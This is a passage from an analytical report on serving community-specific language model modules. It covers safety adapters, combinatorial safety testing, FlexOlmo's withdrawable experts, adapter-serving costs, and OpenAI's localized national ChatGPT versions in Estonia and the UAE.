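The router can no longer reduce the safety adapter's weight, whatever scores it gives the communities. But the adapters' effects are added together, so a community adapter that pushes in the opposite direction can still cancel some of the safety adapter's effect. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a related remedy, a safety patch that a developer applies to an already tuned model without further training. SafeMERGE writes the repair into each adapter, which makes it harder to remove but means repeating it whenever a community updates its module.

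A filter is usually a separate model, often called a guard, that checks requests, replies or both. Since the developer doesn't tune it for each community, one guard can protect every module. Even a guard that caught 90% of harmful replies would cut Llama-3.1's harmful-reply rate after mathematics tuning from 28.3% to 2.8%, and its rate after SafeMERGE from 8.8% to 0.9%, assuming it caught both models' harmful replies equally well. Combining SafeMERGE with a guard would therefore work better than using either alone.

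One guard may not work equally well in every language. *BYOL* (2026), which describes how to adapt models to languages with little training data, reports that merging helps preserve safe behaviour learned in English but is unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages. It suggests building guards for single languages or small language families. The developer would then have several guards to maintain, and the common standard would depend on whether they apply the same rules consistently.

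A filter also can't supply a good answer that the model failed to write. Someone who asks about suspected methanol poisoning needs to be told that it is an emergency. If a community's module gives dangerous advice instead, a filter can block the reply, but the user still doesn't learn what to do. For requests like this, the base model or an always-active module has to contain the right behaviour, and a filter can only be a backup.

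### How many combinations to test

Modules that are safe alone can be unsafe together. The amount of testing a developer needs therefore depends on how many modules the system can combine. With 20 community modules and a fixed switch that selects one for each user, there are 20 versions to test. If a router can blend any two, the number of pairs is

20 × 19 / 2 = 190

If it can activate any number of modules, each one is either on or off, and the number of possible subsets is

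2²⁰ = 1,048,576

One of these is the base model with no community module. One more community adds 20 pairs and doubles the number of subsets. These figures leave out the router's weights, which can vary continuously, so two users with the same active modules may get different blends.

The tests also have to be repeated in each language, because *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found that safety depends on the language of the test. Testing the 20 single modules and 190 pairs in nine languages takes 1,890 tests. With 500 harmful instructions in each, as in Arora and colleagues' study, there are 945,000 replies to judge. A language model can do most of the judging, but updating a module means repeating the tests for every pair that includes it.

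Testing every subset isn't practical, and sampling gives only a limited guarantee. A developer who tests 300 subsets at random and finds no failures can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all subsets fail. But 1% is more than 10,000 subsets, and users may reach some of them much more often than others. Sampling from the combinations the router selects would be more informative, though its selections can change as new users arrive.

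Open models make the problem larger, because their developers don't control what others build with them. *Safety Direction Adapter* counted about 2,700 published models that their creators had labelled as derived from four small open models. Its main safety evaluation covers 14 models from two of those families.

A merged model has only one set of weights to test, but the developer has to retest it after every merge. With routing, a developer can make testing manageable by limiting how many modules can be active at once. A limit of two leaves 210 combinations to test (20 single modules and 190 pairs) instead of over a million, but the router would have to leave out one community's module when a question concerns three communities.

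## Modules that their owners can withdraw: FlexOlmo and its Danish successor

Removing a module leaves fewer combinations to test. A community may also want its module removed because it objects to the system's answers or has lost the right to use some of the module's training text. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed FlexOlmo for such cases. Organisations such as hospitals and banks train expert modules on their own computers, contribute them without sharing the data, and can withdraw them later.

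### How separately trained experts fit together

FlexOlmo starts from a public model with 7 billion weights, trained on general web text. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second feed-forward network to every layer, initially identical to the existing one. The owner then trains the new networks on private data while keeping the public model's weights frozen, including those in the attention blocks. The new networks form an expert that learns to work beside the public one. Because every owner uses the same frozen public model, the experts work together reasonably well, although nobody trained them together. When Shi and colleagues trained the experts without the frozen public one beside them, the average score in a four-expert test fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

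The router scores each expert by multiplying the token's vector x by a row of numbers that belongs to that expert:

sᵢ = rᵢ · x

To create a row, the owner runs a sample of documents through an embedding model and averages the vectors. The owner then trains the row along with the expert, while the public expert's row stays frozen. To assemble the full model, the developer puts the experts side by side and stacks their rows into one matrix, which requires no further training.

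During training, each row competes only with the public row. A news expert's row therefore has to score highly on news, but nothing teaches it to score low on poetry. Shi and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a negative number, bᵢ, to each owner's score, so that the expert has to beat the public one by a margin:

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_public · x

If bᵢ is −0.5 and the public expert scores 2, a news expert must score above 2.5 to outrank it. Adding this margin raised the average score from 45.8 to 46.7.

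### Why deleting a module removes its data

To withdraw an expert, the developer deletes its networks and its row. The owner's data never changed any other weights, because the shared layers were frozen and the other owners trained without it. The remaining model is the one the developer would have assembled if that owner had never taken part.

Suppose the news, public and academic experts score 2, 1 and 0 on a token. The softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Removing the news expert raises the weights of the other two to 0.73 and 0.27 but doesn't change their scores, which never depended on the news data.

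An optional extra step weakens this guarantee. Each owner can pick public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developer then tunes all the rows together on these documents. In the full system, this raised the average score from 51.3 to 52.4. But if an owner later withdraws, its choice of documents will still have affected everyone else's rows. The effect is probably slight, since the documents are public, but a strict withdrawal would mean tuning the rows again without that owner's documents.

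Deletion also doesn't affect copies of the same text in the public data or in another owner's collection. Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* says that contributors can deactivate their data at any time, but this depends on who runs the model. Someone who has already downloaded an expert can keep using it, and a student model distilled from the full system keeps whatever it learned.

### What the tests found

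Shi and colleagues used seven datasets to stand in for private collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. They trained each expert on 50 billion tokens. With the public expert, the full model has 37 billion weights, of which about 20 billion are active for any token.

The FlexOlmo paper reports an average relative gain, on 31 tasks, of 41% over the public model and 10.1% over the best earlier merging method. The averages in its tables match the 10.1% figure but imply a smaller gain over the public model. The average score rose from 42.4 to 52.4 (24%) in the full test and from 36.9 to 47.8 (30%) in the four-expert test. About half of the rise in the full test came from mathematics and code, where the public model had scored only 8.2 and 1.1.

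The four-expert test compares more ways of combining the same data.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Plain average of the experts' weights | 39.6 |
| One expert per question, chosen by Llama-3.1-8B | 40.0 |
| Weighted average of the experts' outputs | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo, rows not tuned together | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, rows tuned together | 47.8 |
| Mixture of experts trained on all the data, same compute | 46.3 |
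| Mixture of experts trained on all the data, twice the compute | 51.5 |

Choosing one expert per question was hardly better than averaging the weights. It was also unstable, since changing the model that chose the expert raised the mathematics score from 21.5 to 41.5. FlexOlmo's advantage therefore depends on how it trains its experts and routes among them, not just on keeping them separate. The NeurIPS version of *FLEXOLMO* gives no error bars because repeating the training would have cost too much, so the smallest differences in the table may be due to chance.

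Shi and colleagues tested withdrawal by removing the news expert. The model got worse at writing news, and its scores on unrelated tasks stayed about the same. A large drop in the news score was unlikely, though, because the public model alone scored 76.0 and the full system 80.7. They report this test for only one expert.

### Recovering the private text

An owner who contributes an expert shares its weights, which can reveal training text. Shi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 documents from the mathematics data. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each document and had it generate ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

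The researchers' extraction attack recovered 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert, and 1.6% from an ordinary model trained on the same data. It recovered 0.1% even from the public model, which had not been trained on the documents, probably because some of them continue in a predictable way. The attack does work, since it recovered 60% from a model that the researchers had deliberately overtrained.

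The extraction rate could be higher for Reddit text than for mathematics, which Shi and colleagues expected to be the worst case. They took mathematics to be the smallest dataset and repeated it three times in training, but their statistics list 20.3 billion tokens of mathematics and only 9.9 billion of Reddit text. A run of 50 billion tokens would repeat the Reddit text about five times.

For sensitive data, FlexOlmo recommends differential privacy, which limits how much any single document can affect the weights during training. A community whose material includes personal testimony might need this protection, but it could also make it harder for the module to learn views that only a few members hold.

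### FlexMoRE: smaller experts for Danish institutions

Each FlexOlmo expert adds about 4.3 billion weights, so a system with many contributors soon becomes too large for ordinary computers. Danish Foundation Models, a project that develops open models for Danish, ran into this limit. Ai2, which had no part in the research, describes the project's goal in *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) as a system that lets users download only the modules for the languages and subjects they need.

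In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the full-size experts with low-rank adapters. They derived these adapters from finished experts rather than training them from scratch. For each matrix in an expert, they subtracted the public model's matrix to get the change Δ. They then used singular value decomposition to split Δ into rank-one pieces, ordered by size, and kept the r largest, which together form a LoRA adapter of rank r.

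If a change had three pieces, with sizes of 10, 3 and 1, keeping only the first would preserve 100 of the 110 units of total squared size, or 91%. The method discards the pieces that change the weights least, but in a community's module those pieces could still matter a great deal to the community.

With four active experts, FlexMoRE averaged 47.18 on six groups of tests, compared with 45.46 for full-size experts. It has 10.75 billion weights instead of 33.27 billion. The published scores for four and seven active experts are identical on five of the six groups, which may be a copying error. With two active experts, FlexMoRE also scored higher, 47.10 to 44.65.

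The best rank varied widely and was higher for reasoning tests than for knowledge tests. Compressing the mathematics expert lowered its average score by 1.3% even at rank 2,048. In the best mixture, the news expert had a rank of 1. Pirchert and colleagues chose these ranks using one of the six groups in the final evaluation, which gives FlexMoRE a slight advantage.

A rank-1 expert is almost identical to the public model, so part of the improvement may come from undoing the damage that full-size experts did to general test scores. The main comparison doesn't include the public model alone, but in Shi and colleagues' tests it averaged 47.5 on the same six groups, about the same as FlexMoRE. The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable, because Shi and colleagues measured a much higher average, 52.2, for their own full system, which had one more expert. Pirchert and colleagues also left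 out the tests of writing news, poetry and code, where specialised experts matter most. The result is good evidence that experts can be much smaller without harming general performance, but weaker evidence that small experts keep everything their owners taught them.

Withdrawal works as before if every adapter attaches directly to the public model. FlexMoRE's design also allows an adapter to build on another adapter, although the experiments didn't use this option. An adapter for Jakarta could then build on one for Indonesia, and the owner of the Indonesia adapter couldn't withdraw it without breaking the Jakarta one.

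### What carries over to communities' values

None of these experts encoded a community's norms. Even the Reddit expert learned little about what Reddit users think, because Shi and colleagues kept discussions from 151 forums relevant to an academic test, then had GPT-4o mini rewrite them as academic multiple-choice questions.

Teaching a model how to behave may also require changes to the layers that FlexOlmo freezes. When Morrison and colleagues tried FlexOlmo's method with reinforcement learning, the model's reward didn't improve. Their tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 after they unfroze the layers that convert tokens to and from vectors. Their method, BAR, averages the shared layers across its four trained experts, so deleting one expert's own networks would leave behind a quarter of its changes to the shared layers. A developer who had kept every expert's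 version of those layers could average the other three again, much as when undoing a merge, but would also have to retrain the router, which was trained on every expert's examples.

The problem may be smaller for values than for tool use, because a community can express its values in ordinary words, while the tool-use expert had to learn new tokens for calling functions. A developer could also give each module its own LoRA adapters for the attention blocks and keep the shared layers frozen, so that deletion would again be complete. Suh and colleagues' adapter learned survey answers without changing the base model's weights. Neither FlexOlmo nor BAR tested this arrangement for values.

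Joining router rows without training them together also gives each owner some control over its own influence. If an owner doubled every number in its row, its expert's positive scores would double, and the router would choose that expert more often. A developer would need to check for this before adding a community's module.

Shi and colleagues found that the router often activated the public expert for every kind of text, so that expert's leanings can affect every community's answers.

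Those leanings matter even more after a withdrawal. If an Indonesian group removed its module, Indonesian users would still get answers about alcohol, but the answers would come from the public expert and other communities' modules. Withdrawing protects the group's text but could leave the group worse represented.

### Three kinds of transparency

A developer can record which modules were active for an answer, and Ai2 says contributors can receive attribution whenever the model uses their data. In FlexOlmo, the router selects four of eight experts in each of 32 layers, so a 200-token reply involves 25,600 expert selections. Each expert would be active half the time even if the selection were random. A useful record would therefore have to summarise the weights the router gives each expert, and even a high weight doesn't prove that a module changed the answer.

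Provenance is knowledge of what a module was trained on. Each FlexOlmo module comes from one known owner, but the system's main attraction is that owners keep their data private, so an auditor may have to rely on the owner's description. The name of the "Reddit" expert, for example, could lead someone to mistake it for a record of Reddit users' opinions. A community could let an auditor inspect the data on the community's own computers without publishing it. Provenance would be harder to establish in Ai2's later system EMO, whose experts develop specialities during training instead of being assigned them at the start.

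Explaining why the model gave a particular answer is harder. As with merged adapters, the developer can remove one module and repeat the question. If the chance of "drinking is unacceptable" falls from 80% to 50%, the module had raised it by 30 points. FlexOlmo suits this test well because deleting a module leaves no trace of it, provided the developer hasn't tuned the rows together.

However, the comparison doesn't show which documents influenced the answer or what reasoning led to it. An Indonesian user who disagreed with the answer could learn that the Indonesian module was active, had trained on newspaper editorials and had changed the answer, but still not know which argument to dispute.

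## The cost of serving many adapters

A developer who keeps modules separate, so that communities can correct or withdraw them, has to store, run and maintain every one.

### Memory for 100 communities

Suppose a developer serves 100 communities with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, and stores each weight in two bytes. One copy takes 16 gigabytes, so a fully fine-tuned copy for each community would take 1,600 gigabytes. That would fill 20 graphics processors (GPUs) of 80 gigabytes each and leave no memory for computation.

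LoRA adapters are much smaller. A pair of matrices has r × (d + k) weights, and for the seven large matrices in each layer of this model, d + k adds up to 81,920. With 32 layers and a rank of 16, an adapter has

16 × 81,920 × 32 ≈ 42 million weights

and takes 84 megabytes. One base model with 100 adapters therefore needs about 24 gigabytes, and a single merged model needs 16.

| Memory for weights, gigabytes | 10 communities | 100 communities | 1,000 communities |
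|---|---|---|---|
| Separate full models | 160 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| One base model with adapters | 17 | 24 | 100 |
| One merged model | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Adapters range in size from megabytes to gigabytes. The adapters in *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) have rank 6 and change only two matrices per layer of Llama-2-7B, so each takes 6.3 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* that each adapter for a model with 200 billion weights takes about 2 gigabytes, so 500 adapters would take a terabyte. FlexOlmo's full-size experts are even larger relative to their base model, which is why its Danish successor compressed them.

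The GPU also has to hold the key-value cache, the intermediate results that a model keeps for every token of each conversation in progress. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token, so one 84-megabyte adapter uses as much memory as 640 tokens, and 100 adapters use as much as 64,000. With the merged model, the same GPU could hold 32 more conversations of 2,000 tokens each than it could with 100 adapters loaded.

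### Different adapters in one batch

To generate each token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore process many users' requests in a batch and read the weights once for all of them. In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) found that generating the next token for short texts took 11 milliseconds for one request and 13 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

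With 100 separate models, a server can batch an Indonesian user's request only with other Indonesian requests. With adapters, it can compute W₀x for everyone at once, then add B₁A₁x for the Indonesian user and B₂A₂x for the Swedish one. The adapter terms take little arithmetic, since an adapter of 42 million weights is about 0.5% the size of the base model. But as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains, the server can't fuse different users' adapters into the same large multiplication. It has to fetch many small matrices and apply each to the right requests.

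Chen and colleagues wrote special GPU code for this step. Their server, Punica, handled 12 times as much work as existing servers on the same hardware and added 2 milliseconds per token. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) kept the adapters in the computer's main memory and copied only those in use to the GPU. With a 7-billion-weight model on one GPU, it completed 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. A server that ran a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter completed 2.04 requests per second with 5 copies and ran out of memory with 100.

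Later tests show a larger slowdown when many adapters are in use at once. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a September 2026 version of vLLM, a popular open-source server, with 256 requests in each batch. Raising the number of different adapters in the batch from 8 to 128 increased the time per token from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for a 3-billion-weight model and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds for a 7-billion-weight one. This is compatible with S-LoRA's result, because most of its 2,000 adapters were idle at any moment. Speed depends much more on how many communities have someone waiting for an answer than on how many adapters are stored.

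Much of the slowdown came from the software. vLLM divided GPU work into blocks of 16 requests, and for each adapter it set aside enough blocks for the whole batch. An adapter with 10 requests needed one block but got 16 blocks. Matching the number of blocks to each adapter's actual requests more than doubled the requests completed per second with 128 adapters, without changing what the adapters compute.

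LoRazor's other method stops using the adapter partway through a reply and lets the base model finish. This is riskier for communities' values because the base model's leanings could return, for example in a reply about alcohol. Together, the two methods completed 2.6 to 3 times as many requests as vLLM, and accuracy on mathematics, database queries, medicine and science fell by 1.8 points on average. Li and colleagues didn't test adapters tuned to values.

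Communities that share a server can also slow each other down. Jaiswal and colleagues found that when a server handled adapters of rank 8 and rank 128 together, the slowest 5% of rank-8 requests waited at least 84% longer for their first token than when all the adapters had rank 8. The delay occurred because the GPU code sized its work for the largest adapter in the batch. A developer can avoid this by giving every community's adapter the same rank or by grouping adapters of similar size. Jaiswal and colleagues' method, which groups adapters this way and also balances the load between servers, needed up to 50% fewer GPUs than S-LoRA for the same traffic.

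Changing modules during a conversation adds another delay. The key-value cache depends on the adapter that produced it, so a new adapter normally has to process the whole conversation again before it can respond. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) notes that on a busy server such delays spread to other users through the queue. *Activated LoRA* addresses this problem by reusing the earlier cache. A fixed switch avoids it by keeping each user on one module.

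### Several adapters in one request

A request that concerns several communities may need several adapters. A server that can apply only one adapter per pass must process the whole text once per adapter, so K adapters and N tokens take K × N units of work. MoLoRA sends each token to its own adapter in a single pass, which takes N units.

Shah and Wagle measured 5.88 milliseconds for four passes over 2,048 tokens and 1.43 milliseconds for one pass with routing by token. With a complete 4-billion-weight model and four different adapters, the first method took 179 milliseconds and the second took 41.5. When every request used the same adapter, both methods took about 80 milliseconds.

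The fourfold saving is relative to repeating the whole pass. S-LoRA and Punica already run different users' adapters in one pass, so a system that assigns one module to each user gains nothing from routing by token. In the abstract of the ICML version, Shah and Wagle claim optimality only for requests that mix adapters. The count of N also assumes one adapter per token. If the router blends two, the adapter work doubles, but the server still runs the base model only once.

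CuMA blends two of its eight adapters for every token. Sun and colleagues compared the rank-8 version with a single LoRA adapter on Qwen3-8B, serving one request at a time.

| Qwen3-8B, one request at a time | Peak memory, gigabytes | Delay before first token, milliseconds | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single LoRA adapter | 15.4 | 45.5 | 44.2 |
| MixLoRA (router sees only the text) | 16.5 | 105.4 | 36.5 |
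| HydraLoRA (router sees only the text) | 16.4 | 112.2 | 35.8 |
| CuMA, rank 8 | 16.2 | 124.5 | 34.8 |

A 200-token reply would take about 5.7 seconds with CuMA and 4.5 with the single adapter. Sun and colleagues attribute CuMA's longer initial delay to encoding the user's profile and computing the routes. Encoding the profile probably accounts for little of the extra delay, since the two systems that route without a profile were almost as slow. These figures don't show how CuMA would perform on a busy server, where many requests share the base model's work.

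### Data, training and testing

Collecting a community's preferences can cost far more than storing its adapter. Sun and colleagues used a version of the Community Alignment dataset with 192,137 comparisons from five countries, or about 38,000 per country. At that rate, 100 communities would need about 3.8 million comparisons, which would take people about 64,000 hours at one minute each. Routing and merging both need this data, so the expense isn't a reason to prefer either.

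Training takes relatively little compute. *Adaptive Minds* (Shekar and Krishnan, 2026) reports training times of 171 to 354 minutes for each of four skill adapters on a 9-billion-weight model. At the average of 263 minutes, training 100 adapters would take about 440 hours on one GPU. The developer then has to test every version, and also every combination if a router can blend modules.

### Adding a community without retraining the router

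With a fixed switch, adding a community means adding one entry to a table. A trained router like CuMA's has learned to score a particular set of adapters, so adding one usually requires training the router further. LoRAWeaver avoids this by comparing each request with examples from each adapter's training data.

For every adapter, D Souza and colleagues run 20 examples through the base model and average the internal representations at each layer. They pass that average through the adapter's matrices and store the direction of the result, p. When a request arrives, they average its representation in the same way to get h̄, pass it through every adapter and compute

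score = cos(BAh̄, p)

Each layer then blends the three adapters with the highest scores. Suppose two adapters have the stored direction (1, 0), and the request produces (2, 1) in the first and (6, 8) in the second. Their scores are 0.89 and 0.60, so the first ranks higher although the second reacts more strongly. In tests with Llama-2-7B, scoring by direction beat scoring by strength of reaction by 13.3 points.

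The tests used 48 adapters for language tasks. LoRAWeaver averaged 50.2 with Llama-2-7B and 56.9 with Llama-2-13B, compared with 52.1 and 54.6 for a trained selector. The adapter trained for each task scored 58.2 and 62.7, so a developer who already knows which module a user needs would lose accuracy by using LoRAWeaver instead.

Selection takes 0.006 seconds per adapter, or 0.29 seconds for 48. At the same rate, 100 adapters would add 0.6 seconds before each reply, several times CuMA's total delay before the first token. D Souza and colleagues also warn that the stored directions may reveal information about the examples used to create them, which matters if a community wants to keep its data private.

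Shekar and Krishnan use the base model as a router that chooses an adapter from written descriptions. With 30 adapters, it made an acceptable choice for 59 of 60 test questions. Adding an adapter to the router requires only a new description. The router was less reliable when no words in a question pointed to a particular adapter, and it usually left those questions to the base model.

Both methods choose adapters based on the topic of the request. To route by community instead, the developer would have to add the user's profile to the text or use a fixed switch.

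### When the base model changes

An adapter stores changes to one particular set of weights. If the developer replaces the base model, W₀ changes, and the old BA no longer has the effect it had in training. It may not even fit the new matrices, which can have different dimensions.

When Apple opened its on-device language model to outside developers in 2025, it told them in its documentation that each adapter works with only one version of the model. Developers therefore had to train a new adapter for every new version and keep the old one available for users who hadn't updated their devices.

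For 100 communities, a new base would require another 440 hours of training at the earlier rate and new tests for every module. When D Souza and colleagues moved from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, they trained only four adapters because they considered a second large set too expensive to build. A developer can postpone the work by keeping the old base for communities that haven't moved to the new one, but then has to serve two base models.

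Shared models also have to be rebuilt when the base model changes. A developer who merges adapters has to retrain them all and merge them again, and one who trains jointly has to repeat the joint run. Joint training is easier to organise because it's a single run, but it requires every community's data in one place.

### Revising a shared model

The designs differ more in how much retesting they need when one community changes its values and the base stays the same. With separate adapters and a fixed switch, the developer has to retest only that community's adapter. A new merge or joint run can change the answers every community gets, so the developer has to retest for all 100.

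Suppose each of 100 communities revises its values once a year, and joint training takes as much computing as training 100 adapters. The table shows the work required over one year, where one test is a check of the system's answers for one community.

| Design and schedule | Adapter trainings, or the equivalent | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters, fixed switch | 100 | 100 |
| Merging after every revision | 100 | 10,000 |
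| Merging four times a year | 100 | 400 |
| Joint training after every revision | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Joint training four times a year | 400 | 400 |

A developer can reduce the computing a shared model needs by releasing revisions in batches, but a community that objects to an answer may then wait three months for a correction. If N communities each make c revisions a year, separate adapters take c × N trainings. Joint training with m releases a year takes the equivalent of m × N of these trainings, so it needs less computing only when m is less than c. The same formula applies to distillation, plus the computing to run the teachers.

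### How traffic decides the cheaper design

At low traffic, the merged model and the separate adapters cost about the same to serve. One 80-gigabyte GPU can hold either the merged model or the base model with all 100 adapters, and the developer pays for that GPU either way. Separate adapters are then usually cheaper overall, because they cost less to revise.

At high traffic, small differences in speed cost more than maintenance. Suppose a merged model needs 10 GPUs running all year. If adapters reduced the number of tokens per second by a fifth, about as much as in CuMA's test, the developer would need 13. The three extra GPUs would add 26,280 GPU-hours a year, while joint training four times a year would take about 1,760. If values rarely change, the shared model is clearly cheaper. These figures leave out the time of the people who run the tests, which could make the shared model more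 expensive when revisions are frequent.

A third option is attractive when a single community sends many requests. If the Indonesian module receives enough requests to fill a GPU, the developer can add its adapter to a copy of the base and run that copy alone. This requires no extra copy of the base, since the GPU would have needed one anyway, and the combined model runs as fast as the base. In S-LoRA's tests, adding the adapter to the base was faster with a single adapter but slower once the server had to switch among more than two.

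Serving real traffic may require a mixture of these arrangements. Jaiswal and colleagues examined a company with more than a thousand adapters. On one of its base models, the five busiest adapters received over 70% of requests, and most of the others received far less than 1% each. They suggest running the busiest adapters as finished copies on dedicated servers and letting the rest share a base model. Rules about customer data also required the company to keep some models in particular regions. National communities could face similar rules, and a developer who can't pool their traffic would lose part of the saving from a shared base.

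| Situation | Usually the cheapest design |
|---|---|
| A few communities, each busy enough to fill a GPU | A finished copy of the model for each |
| Many communities with little traffic each, or frequent revisions | One base model with separate adapters |
| Heavy total traffic spread over many communities, with rare revisions | One shared model |

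## National versions of ChatGPT

A country with millions of users can easily generate enough traffic to keep its own copy of a model in use. In May 2025, OpenAI began offering governments a customized ChatGPT for their citizens through its OpenAI for Countries programme (OpenAI, 2025). *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company would adapt the chatbot.

OpenAI argues that only a few countries can develop leading models themselves, and that most governments would rather adapt the best one available. Every national version therefore starts from the same global model, and OpenAI adjusts it to local languages, laws and norms. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, limits these adjustments.

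### Which promises apply where

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls the firmest limits red-line principles, some of which apply to every deployment, whoever the customer is. OpenAI won't allow its models to help with severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also won't allow anyone to use them for manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes.

OpenAI makes further promises only for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT. In these products, localization may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires OpenAI to leave out information, it promises to include a notice in each affected response that gives the type of information and the reason, without revealing the information. OpenAI also promises to mark anything it adds.

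| Principle | Ordinary ChatGPT | Organisations' accounts and systems built on OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| No severe harm, manipulation or mass surveillance | Required | Required |
| Protection of users' privacy | Required | Required |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Promised | Encouraged |
| Localization doesn't override objectivity | Promised, except where the law requires otherwise | Encouraged |
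| Disclosure of significant changes | Promised | Encouraged |

A version a ministry runs for its own staff would probably fall under the last column, so the promises most relevant to a political dispute would be optional.

OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that objectivity is also only a default, which users and developers can override with an explicit instruction. The company pledges never to use system messages, the instructions it adds to conversations, to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. But a government that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's models counts as a developer, so it could ask for a particular point of view as long as it respected the red lines and the other fixed rules.

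Under the consumer rules, an Indonesian and a Swede who ask ordinary ChatGPT whether drinking is wrong should get much the same content, perhaps in a different tone. OpenAI therefore varies the style by country and keeps one shared model for the substance. CuMA's router, by contrast, uses the profile to change the answer itself. OpenAI's rule protects facts from local pressure, but it does nothing about value homogenization, because every national version keeps the global model's leanings.

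### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the five values OpenAI reorganised it around: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged. The exception for local law is in the red lines section, so it should still apply.

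The revision does affect tone. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that style should follow each user's preferences, language and culture. It kept the rule on objectivity. Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one.

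Mowshowitz quotes one of the new examples, in which a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" later asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives both supporters' and critics' views, while the bad one quietly adopts a Democratic slant. If OpenAI treats nationality the same way, knowing that a user lives in Jakarta wouldn't justify leaving out the case for tolerating alcohol. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the revised text.

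### Students in Estonia

In its localization policy, OpenAI names one pilot, a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students. The pilot is part of AI Leap, a national programme led by the education ministry. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the state and the private sector each pay half the cost.

Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes the pilot year, which covered all 154 upper secondary schools and roughly 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11. Teachers got access several months before their students, because schools had no legal basis for using AI in formal teaching until the law changed in December 2025. By March 2026, 71% of teachers had activated the ChatGPT and Gemini accounts the programme gave them.

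OpenAI adapted this version to local curricula and teaching methods. Its education newsletter, *The Future Starts in This Room*, mentions prompts customized to Estonian teaching and culture, which suggests that at least part of the localization was done through written instructions rather than changes to the model's weights. Instructions are easier to check than an adapter because a ministry official can read them, object to a sentence and have OpenAI replace it the same day.

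The student versions of ChatGPT and Gemini use questions to guide students towards a solution instead of giving it immediately. Visak, who speaks for AI Leap, told Eesti Elu that the programme isn't trying to compete with the tools students already use at home.

Estonia also negotiated terms that an individual user couldn't get. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that OpenAI and Google can't train their models on the students' data and must store it in agreed data centres. The ministry had also talked to the French company Mistral but found that its product wasn't ready.

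According to OpenAI (2026), ChatGPT Edu had reached over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers in Estonia by May 2026. OpenAI is studying the effects on learning with AI Leap, the University of Tartu and Stanford, and has promised to publish the findings. Because the study is about learning, it may reveal little about values. An algebra tutor rarely has a reason to change which facts it emphasises. History lessons would be a harder test, because a national curriculum also determines which events to emphasise.

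### A government version for the United Arab Emirates

The plan for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is more contentious. On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, the news site Semafor reported that the company was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a tuned version of ChatGPT. G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser. OpenAI's policy mentions possible pilots in "other countries" without naming the UAE.

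Most of what the public knows comes from *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), which draws on several kinds of source.

| Statement about the UAE version | Source |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is designing it for the country's government | OpenAI officials |
| It will accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions | People familiar with the matter |
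| The UAE hopes it will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's | One person who worked on the project |

The most serious statement therefore comes from one unnamed person and describes what the customer hoped for. It doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed. The two parties were still working out the details, and Albergotti wrote only that the result "may come with content restrictions".

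Albergotti reports that OpenAI "adds new layers" through post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training, because retraining the whole model would cost too much. The new layers could be something like an adapter, which OpenAI could remove or test separately, or the phrase could loosely describe ordinary fine-tuning.

OpenAI's business in the country has grown since then. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes agreements from November. In one project, OpenAI's models will help officials check permit applications against government rules, with each assessment traceable to the rule behind it. A pilot is already checking food imports. OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement with Inception42 to spread its Frontier platform through government, business and education. UA.News' *Adnoc to deploy OpenAI frontier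 AI under G42 deal* identifies Inception42 as a G42 subsidiary.

Neither report mentions a ChatGPT tuned to Emirati politics. OpenAI may have made the project part of these agreements, changed it or dropped it. The agreements include in-country processing, but that doesn't require a different model, since the same weights can run in Abu Dhabi and California.

### Who speaks for a country

When a government is the customer, it decides which values represent the country. Estonian voters can replace their government, which already sets what schools teach. The UAE is a monarchy in which most residents are foreign citizens. A chatbot that reflected the ruling family's views might represent neither those residents nor the Emiratis who disagree with the family, and even an accurate average of the whole population's views would hide those of minorities.

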